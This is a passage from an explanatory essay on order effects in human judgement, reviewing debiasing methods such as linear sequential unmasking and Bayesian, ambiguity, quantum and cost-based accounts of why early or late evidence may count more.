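General experience offers little reliable protection. Koch and colleagues found that years in auditing didn't reduce recency. Experience of the steel industry, where the case was set, did reduce it in their first experiment (p = 0.030), but experience had no significant effect in the second. They looked at several personal characteristics, so the one positive result could be chance. However, an earlier study of auditors also found that experience of the specific task helped, which makes it more plausible that specific experience reduces recency.

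Training has worked less well. In the 1993 experiments on the belief-adjustment model, recency persisted after people were trained to understand the task and assess the evidence. Better training might still work, but a course that only explains the task or warns people about recency shouldn't be counted as a solution until someone has tested it with a reversal design.

### Changing the order, or imagining another one

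Organisations can also change the order of evidence. In Engel and colleagues' second experiment, mixing the two sides' evidence gave a conviction rate between the rates for the two orders that kept each side's evidence together. A court could do something similar by hearing both sides on one issue before moving to the next. This limits the advantage of going last but doesn't make people weigh the evidence equally. It may also break up the sequence of events, which is the best arrangement according to the story model. Search researchers have similarly reshuffled documents to offset an order effect.

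People using the *time-reversal heuristic* imagine that they received the same evidence in a different order. Someone who has read a successful study and then a failed replication imagines that the failure came first. If that would change their verdict, they have reason to reconsider how much weight they gave each result. *Do Researchers Anchor Their Beliefs on the Outcome of an Initial Study?* recommends this check, but its abstract does not report that using it reduced recency. The check may also be harder than it sounds, because people who already know both results have to guess how they would have reacted to them in another order.

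Forensic scientists have proposed a more formal method, *linear sequential unmasking*, which controls when an expert sees each piece of information. A handwriting expert would examine the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing, and wouldn't learn of a confession that had no bearing on the comparison. An expanded version ranks relevant information by how objective it is, how much it bears on the task and how likely it is to bias the expert.

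Experts may disagree about which evidence to examine first. In *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues (2024) asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's statement in a fictional abuse case. The file contained a transcript of the child's police interview, a video of it and a statement by the suspect. Nineteen said they would read the transcript, watch the video and then read the suspect's statement. Sixteen would start with the video and then read the transcript. Those who favoured the video called it the most accurate record, while others worried that seeing the child's emotions would sway them.

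Otgaar and colleagues favour starting with the video, but their survey measured preferences and can't show which order leads to better assessments. The method also guards mainly against early information affecting how an expert interprets later evidence. If an expert gives extra weight to whatever comes last, examining the most objective evidence first could leave it with too little influence on the final opinion. Writing down a conclusion before seeing the rest of the file at least makes it possible to check how much the later information changed it.

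## Is it a mistake to let order or negativity count?

An order effect is an error if the pieces of evidence are independent given the truth and what is being judged doesn't change while they arrive. The correct judgement is then the same in every order, so if two people see the same evidence in different orders and reach different judgements, at least one of them is wrong.

Two people who see the same evidence in different orders can also lose money because they disagree. In the earlier four-item example, discounting old evidence left a person 39% sure that a product was good after one order and 61% sure after the other. Suppose a ticket pays £100 if the product is good. The person at 39% would sell the ticket for £40, and the person at 61% would buy it for £60. A trader who buys from the first and sells to the second makes £20 whether or not the product is good, and the two people together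 lose £20.

The economist Robin Hanson applies this principle to a lifetime of learning in *Evidence Order Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias. Most children learn that their own country is unusually justified in its wars. They later hear that foreign children learn the same about their own countries, but mostly keep their original view. Academics' opinions on the main questions in their field similarly tend to depend on where they went to graduate school. Hanson argues that adults should correct for the order in which they happened to learn things. A summary of the foreign lessons is usually enough for them to predict how the full lessons would have affected them.

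One reader replied that this treats two claims as one. The first is that the order shouldn't matter if you have carefully considered both A and B. The second is that someone who has studied only A should move towards the view of people who have studied only B. The second doesn't follow from the first, because it depends on how reliable those people are, and the reader asks whether we should also move towards the beliefs of a cult. Hanson's examples mostly involve the second, less certain claim, since years of lessons and a summary of someone else's lessons are not the same evidence. Hanson expects that people would keep their first view even after hearing the other side in full, but doesn't test this. Students may also choose graduate schools whose views they already share.

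Another reader defended old beliefs because they have stood the test of time. That is a good reason to trust them, but it depends on the tests they have passed rather than on the order in which they were learned.

### When the target changes

Bayes' rule produces a recency effect if the thing being judged can change. In the earlier example, good restaurants serve a good meal 80% of the time and bad ones 20%. Suppose each restaurant also has a 10% chance each month of switching from good to bad or back. A diner who starts at 50% and has a good meal in May is 80% sure that the restaurant is good. By June, the possibility of a switch has lowered this to 74% (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and a bad meal then lowers it to 42%. If the bad meal comes first, the diner ends at 58%.

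But if the diner wants to know how good the restaurant was in May, the earlier meal should weigh more. The same calculation then gives 58% when the good meal came first and 42% when the bad meal came first.

People adjust how much they rely on recent events. In *Learning Myopia*, Jones and Sieck (2003) had 100 students use symptoms to diagnose 150 imaginary patients with one of two invented diseases. The students learned the right answer after each diagnosis. The chance that a patient had the same disease as the previous one was 70% in one group, 30% in another and 50% in a control group, where the previous patient's disease was useless as evidence. Compared with the control group, students relied more on the previous case when diseases tended to repeat and less when they tended to alternate.

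But the adjustment was incomplete. Even students in the control group relied on the previous case. When two patients in a row had identical symptoms, they judged the second patient 15 percentage points more likely to have a disease if the first had turned out to have it.

A second experiment, with 237 students, included a more complicated pattern in which each patient's disease tended to match the previous patient's but differ from that of the patient before that. The previous patient was as informative in this group as in a group with simple repetition, but the students who saw the complicated pattern gave that patient about as much weight as the control group did. They seem to have noticed whether diseases generally came in runs, but not the finer pattern.

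Discounting old evidence may therefore be a useful habit in a changing world. It still led to wrong answers in the bead experiments described earlier, where all the beads came from one box.

### When the reliability of a source is unknown

Early evidence can also affect how much trust a later source deserves. Suppose two experts disagree about a claim that starts with a 50% chance of being true. Each expert is equally likely to be reliable, and right 90% of the time, or to be guessing, and right 50% of the time. An expert of unknown quality is therefore right 70% of the time on average.

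If one expert says that the claim is true, a listener should be 70% sure of it. If the other then says that it is false, the listener should return to 50%. The listener should also lose some trust in both experts, because they can't both be right: each one's chance of being reliable falls from 50% to about 40%. A full Bayesian calculation, which tracks the claim and both experts together, gives these same figures whoever speaks first.

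*Distrust in Experts and the Origins of Disagreement* (Hsiaw and Cheng, 2016) describes a shortcut called *pre-screening*. The listener uses an expert's statement to revise the expert's credibility, then uses the revised credibility to decide how much the same statement should count. In the example, the listener is 70% sure after hearing the first expert, and correctly lowers the second expert's chance of being reliable to 40%. But the listener then uses this lower figure to discount the second expert's statement, and ends at 54% instead of 50%. If the experts speak in the opposite order, the listener ends at 46%.

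The mistake is to count the disagreement twice, and its effect can build up. With two experts on each side, a listener who uses the same shortcut ends up 69% confident in the claim if its supporters speak first and 31% confident if its opponents do. A full Bayesian calculation gives 50% in either order.

Hsiaw and Cheng conclude that people can disagree about both the facts and the experts even if they started with the same beliefs and received the same information. Surveys alone would be weak evidence for this, because perfect Bayesians who had received different information would also tend to trust the experts who agreed with them. A better test would randomize the order of the experts.

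Trust in advisers depends on the order of their advice. *First Impressions Matter: An Experimental Investigation of Online Financial Advice* reports that people more often followed advisers who gave good advice before bad, and that advisers could exploit this by choosing the topics and their order. Following such an adviser can be reasonable, because a client who has received only good advice so far has reason to follow the next piece, even if it turns out to be bad. It would be a mistake if clients who had seen and understood all the advice still rated an adviser differently depending on whether the good or bad advice came first.

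In another experiment on financial advice, Agnew, Bateman and colleagues found a more worrying pattern. People used unclear signals to confirm their first impressions. Almost two thirds of participants made choices that fitted a model of learning with limited memory. Someone who can't remember each piece of advice may be unable to reassess it later.

### When someone chose the order, or attention is costly

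Order is evidence if it depends on what the speaker thinks. Suppose that enthusiastic referees open a letter with praise 80% of the time, and lukewarm ones 40% of the time. An employer thinks a referee is equally likely to be either. If the letter opens with praise, the probability that the referee is enthusiastic rises from 50% to 67%. If a letter with the same points opens with criticism, the probability falls to 25%. The employer is therefore not making a mistake by reading the two letters differently.

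This defence works only when the order could have been informative. It doesn't cover the primacy effect in Sullivan's lists, which did not depend on whether participants thought a computer had shuffled the words. It also doesn't cover trials, where the rules set which side speaks last.

Attention is another legitimate reason for early evidence to matter more. Suppose a shopper will buy a product if it is more likely to be good than bad, and two favourable reviews have raised the probability to 80%. The one remaining review can at most halve the odds, so even if it is unfavourable, the shopper will be at least 67% sure and will still buy. Reading it would be wasted effort because it can't change the decision. As Rabin and Schrag (1999) point out in *First Impressions Matter*, people for whom processing information takes effort would naturally stop once their beliefs are strong enough.

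Stopping early justifies ignoring later evidence, but it doesn't justify becoming more certain than the early evidence allows. It can also lead to serious errors. Rabin and Schrag describe a 1964 experiment by Bruner and Potter in which about 90 people watched blurred pictures gradually come into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a severe blur eventually identified the pictures, compared with more than half of those who started with a light blur. The first group saw everything the second group saw, and more, so their early guesses apparently kept them from recognising the pictures later.

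### Misreading contrary evidence

In Rabin and Schrag's model, people sometimes misread evidence against their current view. Two hypotheses, A and B, start out equally likely, and each signal points to the true one with probability θ. Once a person leans towards one hypothesis, they misread each contrary signal as a supporting one with probability *q*. They don't know that they do this, and they apply Bayes' rule to what they think they saw.

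Suppose θ is 0.75 and *q* is 0.5. A person receives one signal for A and then one for B, which should leave them at 50%. The signal for A raises their belief in A to 75%. Half the time they read the next signal correctly and return to 50%, and half the time they misread it as a second signal for A and rise to 90%. Their final belief in A averages 70%. If the signal for B comes first, the average is 30%, so the model predicts a primacy effect.

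More evidence may not correct the mistake. If the person leans towards the wrong hypothesis, 25% of the signals really do support it, and the person misreads half of the other 75%. So 62.5% of what they see seems to support the wrong hypothesis, and they tend to become more confident in it. Rabin and Schrag calculate that with these values, the person has a 13% chance of ending up certain of the wrong hypothesis, even after an unlimited number of signals. This can happen whenever

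*q* > 1 − 1/(2θ)

which here means a *q* above one third.

The model also implies that people who have recently changed their minds are too unsure of their new view. Suppose two people each think they have seen three signals for A and two for B, so both are 75% sure of A. One of them saw the signals for A first. Two of those three could be misread signals for B, while both signals for B must be real, because they arrived when the person was leaning towards A. An observer who knows about the bias should put the probability of A at only 40%. The other person saw the signals for B first and then switched to A. All three of their signals for A must be real, so the observer should put the probability of A at 87%.

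The evidence for the model is mixed. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, reports that most experiments with sequences of beads or chips that tested for primacy found it, although the more recent ones described earlier mostly found recency. One of three economics experiments that tested for stronger reactions to confirming signals found them. Its participants reacted to confirming signals more than Bayes' rule requires, which misreading contrary signals can't explain.

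People also probably don't mistake a blue chip for a red one. In a 1969 experiment by Pitz, the bias almost disappeared when people could no longer see their previous answer. This suggests that they had wanted to stay consistent with that answer, although in another experiment that year, stating beliefs along the way made almost no difference.

Misreading is more plausible when the evidence is ambiguous. Rabin and Schrag give the example of a teacher who marks an unclear exam answer partly according to what the teacher already thinks of the student. That may be reasonable, but it is not reasonable to then treat the mark as fresh evidence of the student's ability, because this counts the same information twice, as pre-screening does.

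A 1983 experiment by Darley and Gross shows how this might happen. They told 70 undergraduates that a nine-year-old girl came from either a well-off or a poor background, and showed them a video of her in a matching neighbourhood. Some then estimated her reading level, and their estimates for the two backgrounds differed by 0.39 of a school year. The rest first watched her answer questions with mixed success, and their estimates differed by 0.96 of a year, although they had all seen the same answers. Benjamin notes that in richer Bayesian models, people's beliefs can also move further apart after they see the same evidence, so a widening gap is not always proof of an error.

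### Dropping possibilities too early

Bayes' rule needs starting probabilities, and people may not know which to use. Economists call this *ambiguity*. Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, models a person who considers several sets of starting probabilities, drops any that made the latest news too unlikely, and applies Bayes' rule to the rest.

A simplified version of Kovach's example shows how this creates primacy. One of four people committed a theft, and two detectives disagree about the probabilities:

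| | Ann | Bill | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detective Smith | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Detective Jones | 25% | 12.5% | 50% | 12.5% |

After each piece of news, a listener keeps only the detective who gave it the higher probability. Suppose new evidence clears Dan. Jones had given Dan an 87.5% chance of being innocent and Smith had given him 75%, so the listener drops Smith. If the evidence then clears Carla too, Jones's figures make Ann twice as likely as Bill to be guilty, so Ann's probability of guilt is 67%. But if the evidence clears Carla first, the listener drops Jones, who had thought she was the most likely thief. Once Dan is also cleared, Smith's figures give Ann a 50% probability of guilt.

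The early news matters more because it determines whose figures the listener uses afterwards. Kovach shows that only people who never drop any set of probabilities are sure to avoid order effects. The listener could instead give each detective a weight and use Bayes' rule to adjust the weights. If the weights start out equal, Ann ends at 57% in both orders. But someone facing ambiguity may feel unable to choose those weights.

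Kovach derives the model from assumptions about rational choice, not from experiments on order effects. The model shows that primacy can result from a fairly sensible way of handling doubt, but not how often it does. The news in this example rules suspects out completely, whereas reviews and testimony are rarely conclusive.

### Quantum probability

In 2011 Jennifer Trueblood and Jerome Busemeyer proposed a model of order effects that uses the mathematics of quantum theory. It represents a person's state of mind as an arrow. Each question or piece of evidence has its own set of axes, and answering the question or accepting the evidence turns the arrow onto one of them. *Reintroducing the Concept of Complementarity into Psychology* illustrates this with two survey questions, whether Bill Clinton is honest and whether Al Gore is. Answering the Clinton question turns the arrow, so it is in a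 different position when the person considers the Gore question.

The probability of an answer is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and the axis for that answer. In a toy version of a trial, suppose the axis for the prosecution's evidence is 30° from the axis for "guilty", and the axis for the defence's evidence is 60° from it. A juror who accepts the defence's evidence last ends with a 25% probability of guilt (cos² 60°), while one who accepts the prosecution's evidence last ends with 75% (cos² 30°). With only two dimensions, the last item replaces the earlier one, but with more dimensions the earlier evidence can keep some influence.

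The quantum model predicts no order effect if two items share the same axes, as *Descriptive and Foundational Aspects of Quantum Cognition* (2014) explains. The model is flexible because researchers can choose the angles between axes to fit the results. Its best support comes from a prediction, with no adjustable numbers, about pairs of survey questions. The prediction has held in many tests, though not for one type of order effect.

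Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, tested another prediction, that people should repeat their answer if asked again immediately but become less certain of it if a question with different axes comes in between. They asked 325 people about one issue, then a second, then the first again. The results supported the prediction, contrary to earlier claims. Quantum mathematics may not be the only explanation, since a question about another issue could remind people of something relevant. These tests also concern the order of questions about opinions, not the order of evidence about a fact.

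Other findings limit how widely the model applies. *A Quantum Framework for Probabilistic Inference* uses a later version to explain order effects and four other patterns in people's judgements, but finds that ordinary probability describes those judgements better as people become familiar with a task. *Quantum-like models cannot account for the conjunction fallacy* (2016) challenges the use of such models to explain why people sometimes think two things together are more likely than one of them alone. The models can produce this error only if the order of the questions also matters.

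The success of the model in *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition* at describing judgements doesn't justify the paper's conclusion that order effects are "not biases to be corrected away". Whether a defendant committed a crime doesn't depend on which lawyer spoke last, so a juror whose estimate of the probability of guilt does depend on it can be wrong, even if the model predicts that estimate accurately.

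### When a false "safe" costs more than a false "dangerous"

Even if good and bad evidence are equally diagnostic, people may have reason to act more cautiously after bad news, because one kind of mistake can do more harm than the other.

Suppose the evidence leaves a 20% chance that a heater is dangerous. Using a dangerous heater would cost £900 in damage on average, and scrapping a safe one would waste £100. The expected cost of using it is 0.2 × £900, or £180, while the expected cost of scrapping it is 0.8 × £100, or £80. The owner should scrap the heater despite being 80% sure that it is safe. In general, it is better to scrap the heater when

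probability of danger > cost of a false "dangerous" ÷ (cost of a false "dangerous" + cost of a false "safe")

which is 10% here.

None of this is a reason to believe that the heater is probably dangerous. Suppose the owner gives bad evidence so much extra weight that the odds of danger come out six times too high, which turns a probability of 20% into 60%. The owner scraps the heater either way, but the distortion matters if the owner must also decide whether to accuse the manufacturer of selling a dangerous product. If a false accusation would be as bad as a missed one, the owner should make the accusation only when the probability of danger is above 50%. The inflated 60% therefore leads the owner to make an accusation that the correct 20% doesn't justify.

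The distortion can also lead to too much caution. If another heater has only a 4% chance of being dangerous, using it has an expected cost of £36 and scrapping it has an expected cost of £96. The same distortion raises the owner's estimate from 4% to 20%, so the owner scraps a heater worth keeping. The owner has counted the higher cost of a false "safe" twice, in the belief and in the threshold for scrapping.

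A distorted belief could be useful to an owner who can't calculate thresholds and always acts on whichever possibility seems more likely. If their odds of danger were nine times too high, they would make the right choice about every heater with these costs. But the distortion would need to change whenever the costs did, and it would mislead anyone who used the owner's estimate for another purpose.

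This makes many negativity effects hard to classify as errors. When people rate how likeable a stranger is, they may be partly deciding whether to risk trusting them. Experimenters can identify a distorted belief more easily when they ask for a probability, reward accuracy and fix the strength of each signal. Benjamin reviews experiments on how people react to good or bad news that matters to them, such as their test results. Three papers found stronger reactions to good news, three to bad news (one of them only when the outcomes were losses), and five found no difference.

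In one of the studies that found a stronger response to good news, by Möbius and colleagues, participants received signals about whether they had scored in the top half on an IQ test. Measured in log-odds, they moved their beliefs 27% as far as Bayes' rule required after good news and 17% as far after bad news. They underreacted to both kinds of news, and this error was much larger than the difference between the two responses.
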